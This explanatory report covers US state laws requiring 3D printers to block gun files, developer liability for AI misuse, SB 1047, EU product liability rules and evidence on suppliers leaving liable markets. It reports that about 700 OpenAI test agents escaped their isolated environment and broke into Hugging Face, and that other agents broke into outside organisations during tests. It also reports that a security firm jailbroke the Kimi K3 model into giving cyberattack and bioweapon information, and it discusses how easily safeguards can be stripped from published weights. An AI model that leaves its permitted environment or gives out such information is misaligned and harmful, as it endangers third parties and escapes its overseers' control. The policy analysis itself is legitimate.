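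The evidence shows that people print guns and that the practice is growing, but not what share of gun crime involves printed guns. Even if the share is small, preventing a few shootings would justify the rule if printers could refuse gun parts and otherwise work as before. The case for the rule therefore depends heavily on how well a printer can tell gun parts from other objects.

### How a printer would recognise a gun part

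Both states define blocking technology as technology that stops a printer from starting a job until an algorithm has checked that the file would not produce a gun. The June version of California's bill described two ways to build it. In a firmware design, the algorithm runs inside the printer and checks the G-code before the machine moves. In an integrated design, the printer accepts G-code only from one approved slicer, which checks the model and does not generate code for a gun.

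In either case the algorithm would compare the file with a library of known gun parts. It would have to measure how similar the shapes are and reject any file above a chosen threshold, because moving one point on the surface would be enough to defeat a search for exact copies. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth, compared this to a phone app that identifies a tree from a photo. An employee of Physna, which develops shape-matching software, told the Associated Press that the technology was mature and ready for this use. G-code is harder to check than a model because it records the path of the nozzle, which differs if the user turns the part on its side or changes the thickness of the layers.

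People would also try to fool the algorithm. 3D Printing Journal's *Six levels of 3D printer security against 3D-printed guns* describes how a user could add extra material to disguise the shape and cut it off after printing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that only the first designer needs skill, because once a disguised file is published with instructions, anyone who can print a gun today can follow them. To counter this, the June bill required regular updates to the library. A block would probably stop a teenager who downloads a well-known design and presses print, at least until a disguised version is just as easy to find.

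A more basic difficulty is that an object's shape is not enough to determine its intended use. A tube may be a gun barrel or a piece of plumbing, and a prop maker's replica can look just like the real pistol. Weinberg (2026) spent much of his time on this question when he oversaw trust and safety at a large 3D printing service. He accepts gun control as legitimate but concludes that requiring printers to identify gun parts does not work. According to 3D Printing Industry, he points out that a gun component can closely resemble part of a door hinge or the housing of a tool. Photocopiers can block banknotes more easily because central banks print a pattern on the notes for the machines to detect, whereas gun designers have no reason to mark their files.

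The slicer could instead simulate whether the finished object would survive the stresses of firing, based on its wall thickness, material and layer orientation. According to 3D Printing Journal, that would make preparing a print much slower and still produce false positives. For example, the slicer could flag a bracket for a heavy shelf because it is also strong.

Even a fairly accurate algorithm would mostly block harmless print jobs, because gun parts are rare among the things people print. Suppose that one job in 10,000 is a gun part, and that the algorithm blocks 95% of gun parts and 1% of everything else. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any rare target. Out of a million jobs, the algorithm would block 95 of the 100 gun parts and 9,999 harmless objects, so about 99% of the blocked jobs would be harmless. If it blocked only 0.1% of harmless jobs, they would still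 make up more than 90% of the jobs it blocked. Engineers could reduce these mistakes by blocking only close copies of known files, but then more disguised guns would get through.

A user whose print was wrongly refused might have nobody to appeal to. As EFF points out, a manufacturer whose customers cannot easily switch to other software has little incentive to fix its mistakes. Screening would also affect users whose prints were approved. If the check ran on a company's server, the printer would not work offline, and a business would have to send unreleased designs to an outside company.

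Everytown told legislators that the technology already existed. Several bills cite a product made by a Spanish firm with fewer than eight employees, but when the 3D printing magazine All3DP looked into it, the magazine found only a press release from 2024. Physna's software is better evidence that shape matching works in general, but it does not show how often shape matching would confuse a gun part with a hinge.

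### California's bill and California's law

Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2047 in February 2026. Under this bill, unlike the three earlier laws, a seller would break the law by selling a printer without blocking technology, even if the seller knew nothing about the buyer and the buyer never printed a gun. The Assembly passed a strict version in May, Senate committees examined a similar one in June, and amendments in August removed most of it. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) contains the successive versions.

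| | June 2026 bill | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | The state Department of Justice writes guidance by 1 September 2028 | The department waits for a standard from ASTM, then has 24 months to write its own rules |
| Proof of compliance | Manufacturers attest to each model, and the state publishes a list | Optional: the department may ask for attestations |
| Sales ban | From 1 December 2029 | One year after the department publishes its rules |
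| Penalty | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus private lawsuits | None in the text |
| Disabling the block | A misdemeanour if the person intends to make guns | No new offence |
| Exemptions | Printers made only for licensed gunmakers, government, certain industries or prop studios; private resale of older printers | Printers used only for entertainment props |

The rest of the law could not take effect until a standard from ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards for many industries, showed that blocking technology is feasible. Fabbaloo's *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026), an article on a 3D printing news site, reported that ASTM had no such standard. The writer suspected that senators knew the idea would not work but left the decision to ASTM so that voters would not see them oppose a gun law. A kinder explanation is that the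 senators could not judge an engineering dispute themselves and sensibly asked engineers first.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 26 September 2026. Press accounts of its dates and scope vary, partly because some describe the June version. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the department must begin checking for an ASTM standard by 1 July 2027 and then check every quarter. The first check can happen before that date, although *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor's Decision* (Stevenson, 2026) treats it as the end of a waiting period. If the department found a suitable standard on 1 July 2027 and used its full 24 months, the sales ban would begin in mid-2030. If ASTM published one shortly before July 2029, the ban could begin as late as 2032.

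If there is still no standard on 1 July 2029, the department no longer has to look for one. But the text does not repeal the Act or forbid a later check, so a future attorney general might argue that the ban could still take effect. Several reports nonetheless treat that date as the end of the law.

Some of the August changes made the law broader. Udinmwen (2026), in *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, reported that existing machines would be exempt. People can keep them, but the June exemption for private resale is gone, and once the ban begins the law covers anyone who sells a printer without the technology. Everytown called the measure a rule for consumer printers in *LEADING THE WAY* (2026), but the signed version has no exemption for industrial machines. The department may add exceptions by regulation, and it may need to. The missing penalty weakens the law,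 although prosecutors could probably use California's general law against unlawful business practices.

### New York's printer and file rules

New York acted first, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed its law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget. Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, told ABC7 New York that manufacturers "can't have the capacity in their printers" to print guns (*New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns*, 2026). He was openly describing a capability restriction.

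The New York State Legislature's *S. 9005--C A. 10005--C* (2026) prohibits anyone from selling or delivering a printer in the state without blocking technology. As in California, the ban applies regardless of what the seller knows about the buyer. The definition of a printer also includes computer-controlled machines that cut material away, such as milling machines. The only exemption is for buyers who have a state gunsmith licence, a federal firearms licence and written authorisation from the attorney general.

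New York's sales ban does not apply yet. Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* gave state agencies 90 days to convene a working group of experts, who then have a year to recommend standards. The state's criminal justice division has nine more months to issue rules, and the ban starts a year after that. If each step took all the time allowed, the ban would start around May 2029. The working group can instead report that blocking technology is not feasible, in which case there will be no rules unless the group later finds otherwise. The group has no end date, whereas California's duty to check runs out in 2029. EFF objects that the law does not require the group to work in public.

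Read literally, the law's oddly drafted civil penalty of $5,000 per product would not apply to an ordinary printer shop. The penalty applies to a "gun industry member", defined as a business dealing in guns, ammunition, gun parts or gun files, and it counts only those items as products. The attorney general could still get a court order against the shop, and anyone harmed by the violation could sue.

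New York also made it a misdemeanour to knowingly give gun-making files to someone without both licences. Senders have a defence if they reasonably believed the recipient would not use the files illegally, which protects many researchers and journalists. But it is a separate offence to possess the files with the intent to share them with an unlicensed person in New York, and EFF notes that the defence does not clearly apply to it. A journalist could therefore be allowed to send a file but break the law by possessing it with the intent to send it. These offences took effect in late August 2026, long before any rule on printers could take effect.

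### When gun files count as speech

Restrictions on files raise a question that the Bernstein litigation over encryption left unsettled, which is whether the US Constitution protects computer code as speech. *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) concerned a New Jersey law against distributing files for printing guns. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment can protect code, but that because code is also functional, whoever claims protection must show that the code has an expressive purpose or communicates ideas. A federal court in Florida followed this reasoning in *CTRLPew v. Chiu*, a challenge to California's law, and found too little evidence that the gun code was expressive.

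The Third Circuit's test is less favorable to publishers than the Sixth Circuit's ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which treated source code as protected. Someone who publishes a design with an essay on how it works has a better claim than someone who publishes only a file for the printer to execute, and the publisher has to prove the difference. Courts elsewhere do not have to follow the Third Circuit, but its decision makes laws on gun files easier to defend.

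Whether it also helps the printer mandate is less clear. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysts considered whether requiring manufacturers to install software might be compelled speech. They thought the detection algorithm was arguably functional too, but called the law uncertain. They also described "placing a limiting device on machines that can manufacture more than firearms" as a new step. They saw little risk under the Second Amendment because the bill regulated machines, not guns. The California Rifle & Pistol Association disagreed and called the bill a de facto ban on non-compliant printers for most consumers.

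### How printer makers might respond

Opponents of AB 2047 included the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, the American Civil Liberties Union's California affiliate, the San Diego branch of the Democratic Socialists of America, the repair company iFixit and several aerospace firms. Gun owners' groups said that criminals would buy printers out of state while hobbyists paid more. EFF's main concern was surveillance of what people make, and it also considered one spring amendment an admission of failure. The bill had required controls that would stop a technically skilled user, and EFF noted that legislators weakened this to controls that would make foreseeable evasion substantially less likely. The weaker wording is defensible, since controls can be useful even if an expert can bypass them, but it means that the rule would mostly affect people who do not try very hard to evade it.

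A manufacturer's cheapest way to comply may be to stop selling in the state. Fabbaloo's *New York's New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* predicts that some brands would decide one state's customers were not worth the trouble. The Syracuse Law Review's *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* expects that if California joins New York, companies would probably put the blocking technology in every printer they sell, even in states with no such law, because the two markets are so large. Both predictions could come true, with small brands leaving and large ones redesigning. Neither has happened yet because neither ban is in force.

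Open-source printers would have the most trouble complying. Hobbyists like them because anyone can read and replace the firmware, but a user who can replace the firmware can also remove the block. To make the block reliable, a manufacturer would have to lock the machine to approved software. Developers of open-weight AI models face a similar problem, while a printer that must check with a company's server before each job is more like a hosted model. Large printer companies might welcome the mandate, since it would give them a legal reason to shut out rival slicing software.

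The industry is divided over the legislation. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told the Associated Press that his group supports it in both states, but also that "it's not going to work" and that it was mostly a political statement. Adafruit, a company that sells electronics to hobbyists, opposed New York's bill. Gizmodo reported an early objection from its managing editor, Phillip Torrone, that the algorithm would have to find every possible gun component without flagging pipes, brackets, gears and millions of other lawful shapes. Techdirt's *New York's New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* lists the changes he wanted: no mandatory scanning, an exemption for open-source firmware, limited liability for shops, schools and libraries, and a focus on the intent to make guns. Those changes would have made New York's law much more like California's in 2025.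 They would also have left police to find the guns after someone had printed them, which supporters wanted to change.

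## When does liability for misuse fall on the developer of a model?

A person who uses a chatbot to write phishing emails is liable to the people he defrauds. But his victims may never learn who he is, and if they do, he will probably have spent the money. The company that trained the model is easy to find and has far more to lose, so victims and prosecutors have reason to pursue it as well.

Upstream liability is a supplier's legal responsibility to pay for harm done by someone further down the chain. It can change what developers release even when the law doesn't mention models. How often it applies depends mainly on what the victim must prove the supplier knew.

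### How a claim moves from the wrongdoer to the supplier

A claim of aiding and abetting treats the supplier as a participant in the user's wrong. The victim must generally show that the user broke the law, that the supplier knew what the user was doing, and that it gave substantial help. A developer that keeps serving a customer after learning that he runs a fraud ring might meet this test, but knowing that some of its millions of customers are fraudsters is usually not enough.

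Negligence law makes a developer liable for its own carelessness. The victim must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the harm. The developer need not have known about the particular user, as long as it should have foreseen that kind of misuse. American judges often use a test from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion about a drifting barge, under which skipping a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

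Most negligence suits over misuse would still be hard to win. Judges hesitate to hold a company responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime unless the crime was easy to foresee. The victim must also show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's negligence, which is difficult if the criminal could have got the same help from another model or a search engine. Courts in many states generally refuse negligence claims from people who had no prior dealings with the company and lost only money, which rules out claims by many fraud victims.

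Product liability depends on whether the product was defective. In many states, a victim who claims the design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A manufacturer must allow for some misuse, as carmakers do for speeding. For a chatbot, the alternative design might be a filter that refuses certain requests. Courts have long doubted that software is a product, but UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes a suit over a teenager's death, *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against the chatbot's developer proceed. The teenager was the user, so the case did not test whether a developer is liable when a user harms someone else.

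Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that publishing a model's weights for free does not exempt a developer from these duties. He traces the assumption that it does to an old and discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits. In his view, the generosity of giving away code does not remove the reasons for requiring care.

### Four Supreme Court cases on what a supplier must know

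In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony because viewers used its Betamax video recorder to copy films from television. Sony knew some of its customers were probably breaking copyright law. By five votes to four, the US Supreme Court held that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable if the equipment is capable of substantial lawful uses. If Sony had lost, its cheapest way to comply might have been to stop selling recorders.

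In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided and abetted terrorism. A victim's family sued after an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub, because the group recruited on the companies' platforms and their algorithms recommended its posts. The companies knew that terrorists were among their billions of users, but they treated those users like everyone else and had no particular connection with the attack. The justices wanted evidence that a defendant had consciously taken part in the wrong.

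The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to guns in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Mexico alleged that American manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. A 2005 federal law protects gunmakers from most suits over criminals' misuse of their products, with an exception for manufacturers that knowingly break laws on gun sales. Mexico relied on that exception, arguing that the manufacturers had aided and abetted the dealers. The justices unanimously held that failing to stop known bad dealers, without giving them any special help, did not amount to aiding and abetting.

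The Supreme Court issued the strictest ruling, *Cox v. Sony*, on 25 March 2026. Cox, an internet provider, received at least 163,148 notices of copyright infringement over two years and cut off only 32 subscribers for it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury had awarded Sony and other copyright owners $1 billion, and an appeals court had agreed that Cox was liable because it kept serving known infringers.

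The justices unanimously rejected the verdict. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the copyright owner must prove that the company intended the infringement, and can do so only by showing that it encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) adds that the seven-justice majority seems to have abandoned an older test, under which a supplier was liable if it knew about the infringement and contributed materially to it. According to Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026), Justice Sotomayor objected that the ruling made the statutory safe harbour for internet providers obsolete. The safe harbour protects companies that take specified steps, and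 they have little reason to take those steps if knowing about infringement is not enough to make them liable.

In *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*, lawyers at Knobbe Martens expect the decision to affect generative AI services too. After these four cases, an American court is unlikely to treat the developer of a general-purpose model as an accomplice merely for knowing that some users break the law. The Dutch judges who convicted Alexey Pertsev over Tornado Cash were much more willing to blame a developer for designing a tool he could not police.

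All four cases, however, concerned responsibility for someone else's wrong. A victim who sues for negligence or defective design accuses the developer of its own wrong and need not prove intent. AI developers lack the statutory protection that blocks most such suits against gunmakers.

### A release decision with numbers

Suppose a developer can earn $10 million by releasing a model, and there is a 1% chance that somebody will misuse it to cause $2 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $20 million. Let *s* be the share of the harm that the developer expects to pay for, after allowing for victims who never sue and cases that it wins. If the law requires proof of intent, *s* is close to zero. If the developer is liable whether or not it was careless, *s* may be close to 100%. Without safeguards, the developer expects to make 10 − 20*s* million dollars.

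The developer could add a filter that costs $1 million to build and cuts the chance of disaster to 0.2%. The filter would also turn away some lawful customers, reducing revenue by 10%. The expected harm falls to $4 million, and the developer expects to make $(8 − 4*s*) million.

| Expected profit, $ million | *s* = 10% | *s* = 30% | *s* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without a working filter | 8.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
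| Release with a working filter | 7.6 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two formulas give the same result when *s* is 12.5%. Above that share, the developer of a hosted model adds the filter. The developer never withholds the model, because it makes $4 million even when *s* is 100%. Liability has limited what the model can do, and some honest customers have lost out, but most keep the product.

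If the developer publishes the weights, users can remove the filter, so the developer gains nothing by paying for one. It can only publish the model or withhold it, and it withholds the model once *s* passes 50%. A developer that could earn the same $10 million from hosting would stop publishing weights once *s* passes 12.5%, because hosting with a filter then becomes more profitable.

Withholding the open model is sometimes the right decision. If the developer's $10 million is the model's entire benefit, publishing it does more harm than good, because the expected harm is $20 million. But people who download weights for free often get value that the developer never collects. If they gain another $15 million, the total benefit of $25 million exceeds the harm, yet a developer that had to pay for all the harm would still withhold the model.

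The result also depends heavily on the chance of disaster, which nobody can measure well. If it were 0.1%, the open-weight developer would publish at any value of *s*. A cautious lawyer and an optimistic engineer at the same company could agree about the law and still reach opposite conclusions about whether to publish.

### Developers that cannot pay

The calculation assumes that the developer could pay $2 billion. A startup with $100 million cannot lose more than $100 million, whatever a court orders. A 1% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $1 million, so the startup expects to make $9 million by releasing without the filter and $7.8 million with it. It therefore releases the model without the filter even if the law makes it liable for all the harm. In this example, a developer with less than $250 million would not buy the filter at any value of *s*, and one with less than $1 billion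 would always publish its weights.

In "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that judgment-proof defendants, those that lack the assets to pay what they owe, take too little care and do too many risky things. He also showed that they have less reason to buy insurance, because part of what they would be insuring is a loss they would never have to pay.

He found that a negligence rule can work better here than strict liability, under which the defendant pays even if it was careful. If courts regard the filter as reasonable care, a developer that adds it owes nothing for resulting harm. Adding the filter then saves the developer money once it has more than $200 million to lose, compared with $250 million under strict liability.

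Upstream liability can therefore restrict the wrong developers. A rich company with a lot to lose stops publishing weights, while a small or reckless one, or one in a country whose courts will not enforce the judgment, keeps publishing them. Lawmakers can require developers to hold enough insurance to cover the harm. An insurer that had to cover the whole loss would charge at least $20 million for the unfiltered model and at least $4 million for the filtered one, so even a poor developer would have a reason to filter. But an insurance requirement keeps out anyone who cannot find an insurer, including most volunteer projects.

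### The case for upstream liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil made the fullest case for upstream liability in "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024). He argues that because a developer profits from a dangerous model while strangers bear much of the risk, it will take more risk than it would if it had to pay for the harm. Liability corrects this without requiring officials to know which safeguards work. The developer knows its own model best, and once it has to pay for the damage, it will look for the cheapest way to prevent it.

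Weil considers negligence too weak for this purpose. A victim has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken and show that it would have been worth the cost. The most important precautions may not exist yet, and courts will rarely find that a company was careless to train a powerful model at all. He therefore wants courts to treat training and releasing advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives, when developers cannot reliably predict or control the systems' behaviour. Developers would then be strictly liable for the harm these systems cause.

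Ordinary damages also don't work for a disaster so large that no company or insurer could pay for it, or that left no working courts. Weil would charge for the risk earlier. If a smaller accident shows that a developer was risking a much larger one, he argues, the court should add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. He would combine this with compulsory insurance, which would also cover small developers.

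The main weakness of Weil's argument is that developers do not collect all the benefits of their models, so making them pay for all the harm can stop releases that are worth having, as with the free weights above. Governments could compensate by funding open research directly, but that requires a second policy, and legislators might not pass both. Punitive damages for near misses would also require juries to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts disagree widely about that chance. The argument is still strong where the possible harm is very large and mostly falls on people who never used the product. Anyone who accepts it should expect some developers to stop publishing weights, and count that as a success when the model was dangerous enough.

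### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have written a developer's duty of care into statute. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million. These thresholds made it partly model-based regulation, although its penalties depended mainly on harm.

In its final form, the bill required a developer to write a safety protocol before training, protect the weights from theft and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk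 of it. Harm that someone could have caused with publicly available information did not count. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could seek damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for later violations. A court could also disregard corporate boundaries if a developer had arranged them unreasonably to escape liability.

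Derivative models, which are copies that other people have modified, raised the hardest questions. Someone whose further training cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of the modified model and took over the duties. Otherwise, the original developer's duty of care extended to the modified copy. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less than $10 million of further training, so the company that published the weights remained responsible for the easiest kind of misuse.

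Critics said this would end open releases of large models. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, argued that no company could accept liability for whatever strangers did to its model. Jeremy Howard's comparison of models with word processors and browsers was part of the same campaign. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that the shutdown requirement would devastate open-source developers, because nobody would build on a model that its creator might have to switch off.

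Li's objection did not fit the text, because Wiener had already amended the bill so that the shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control. He and the bill's sponsors answered wider criticism by pointing out that startups and academics fell far below the cost threshold, that developers had to be reasonable, not perfect, and that anyone who carelessly enabled a disaster could already be sued for negligence. In August, partly in response to suggestions from Anthropic, Wiener dropped a proposed new agency and criminal penalties for false statements to the state. He also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar duty of reasonable care. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI opposed it.

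Wiener was right that the bill would not have touched most open models, but the critics' prediction was probably right for a model capable of enabling mass deaths. Because safeguards were so easy to remove, a careful lawyer would have concluded that reasonable care meant not publishing such a model. Many of the bill's supporters wanted that result. The underlying disagreement was about whether such a model was close, and the bill's opponents tended to think it was not.

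The legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, so it could miss small, specialised models that were just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. The argument about open weights was not his main reason. Newsom thus preferred a rule that depended more on how models are used. The following year he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not include SB 1047's duty of care.

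A state duty would also have done little about foreign developers. The British security firm Mindgard broke through the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and got it to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). California could have sued a Chinese developer, but it would have had trouble collecting any money awarded.

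### Europe's product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove.

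A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given how someone could foreseeably use it. Somebody else's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. A hosted chatbot that gave a stalker easy help in hurting someone might therefore be defective, even though the stalker was mainly to blame.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. A pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-written scam cannot claim under it, and neither can a company whose systems are hacked. These rules therefore give developers little reason to restrict a model because fraudsters use it.

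Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product is liable. Volunteers can therefore publish weights with relatively little risk of liability, but a large firm that gives weights away to attract customers to its other services may not be exempt. Anyone who substantially modifies a product under their own control can become its manufacturer, which could protect the original developer from some claims that it would still have faced under SB 1047.

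A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims of careless AI companies recover a wider range of losses. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and announced its withdrawal in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Several members of the European Parliament have since returned to the subject because AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke into outside organisations during tests. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has repeatedly said the AI Act is sufficient.

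### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to KQED, the models "were told to hack" but not to leave that environment. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets.

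California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

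Nobody outside OpenAI misused the model, so Bonta does not need to connect the company to a criminal customer or deal with *Cox*. He relies on two areas of California law that do not mention AI: unfair competition, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. A separate suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology uses the state's law on unauthorised computer access and asks for an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI calls that suit "completely without merit" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

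The civil penalties may be small. Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, so if a court treated the 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000. The total would be far larger if the court counted every user whom OpenAI allegedly misled. Bonta is also asking for the profits from the alleged violations and for court orders to end them. A judge who granted such orders might have to decide how OpenAI tests its models and which safeguards it needs first. The orders could then amount to model-based regulation of one company under a law about business conduct.

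The case resembles the near misses Weil had in mind. The measurable damage at Hugging Face was modest, and ordinary compensation would be a negligible expense for a company of OpenAI's size. If the same agents had reached a hospital network, the harm could have been much greater.

### The federal proposals

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct with their models. States would keep their general laws on fraud, child safety and consumer protection. Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares this possible liability shield with the one that protects gunmakers.

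The boundary between liability for a third party's misuse and liability for the developer's own design is unclear, as *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) discusses. Suppose a fraudster uses a model that has no filter. A state could describe its claim as punishing the developer for the fraudster's crime, which the framework would forbid, or for the developer's own poor design, which it might allow. Nearly every claim about misuse can take either form, so developers' protection would depend largely on how Congress and the courts drew the line.

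Several members of Congress want more liability for AI developers. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would let people sue developers under federal law for defective design and failure to warn. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a company that only deployed the model could get the claim against it dismissed if the developer was available and solvent. That helps victims of a bankrupt developer, but it also gives deployers a reason to buy models from rich companies. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would impose a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that in September other senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable steps. According to *Senate AI bill would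 let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the same draft would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, so it would combine a rule on care with a direct capability restriction.

After the Hugging Face attack, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the main federal law against hacking. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley compared agents to other products and said that people who make them recklessly should pay for the damage. Most of his Republican colleagues on the panel were more concerned with staying ahead of China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote for human defendants. He recommended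 strict liability when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

According to 葉, the bill would make a developer criminally and civilly liable for hacking if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Liability in *Cox* depended on what the company intended its customers to do, whereas under the bill it would depend on what the model can do. Any developer of a leading model knows that its agents can hack, so its liability would depend almost entirely on whether its safeguards were reasonable, and users can strip the safeguards from published weights. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models. The bill would not ban them, but if a court held removable safeguards to be unreasonable, publishing a strong open-weight model could become too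 risky for any company with assets to lose.

In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills on company liability and independent testing for the session that begins in January (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*). President Trump could veto these bills.

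## Do suppliers stop selling when they are liable for what customers do?

The developer in the worked example stopped publishing weights once it expected to pay for half the harm. Real companies can also raise prices, buy insurance, redesign the product, or keep selling as before. The best evidence on how they respond comes from outside AI, in industries where suppliers were first sued decades ago and economists have been able to compare the years before and after. The most useful study is Galasso and Luo's *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019), which examines medical implants.

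### DuPont and the makers of medical implants

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Each one contained about five cents' worth of material from the chemical company DuPont. Surgeons liked the implant at first, but after several years they noticed it breaking into fragments and the bone around it wasting away. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, so its patients sued DuPont, which could still pay, filing 651 lawsuits in more than 40 states. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost over $40 million, or more than $60,000 per lawsuit, when it had earned only a few thousand dollars in total from the implants.

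DuPont had sold materials to implant makers since the 1950s, with a warning that it did not make them for medical use and that buyers had to rely on their own medical judgment. After the lawsuits, it refused to supply materials for permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which faced suits over silicone breast implants, stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, citing fear of product liability suits as their main reason. Many of the others would sell only to buyers who promised to cover the supplier's legal losses and could prove they had the insurance or assets to do so.

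American courts already tended not to hold suppliers of sound raw materials liable for what others made from them. DuPont left the market even though the law mostly favoured it, because winning in court cost far more than the business was worth. AI developers could face the same problem. After *Taamneh* and *Cox*, a developer would probably defeat a claim that it had aided a criminal, but its defence could still be expensive unless a judge dismissed the claim early.

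Galasso and Luo studied how the suppliers' exit affected implant makers by counting American medical device patents by year of application, from 1985 to 1995. They compared two groups: narrow technical categories in which at least 80% of patents concerned implants, and the other device categories. They left out jaw and breast implants because research on those might have collapsed for other reasons. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990. After that, implant categories averaged about one patent a year, 36% below the 1.54 implied by the earlier pattern.

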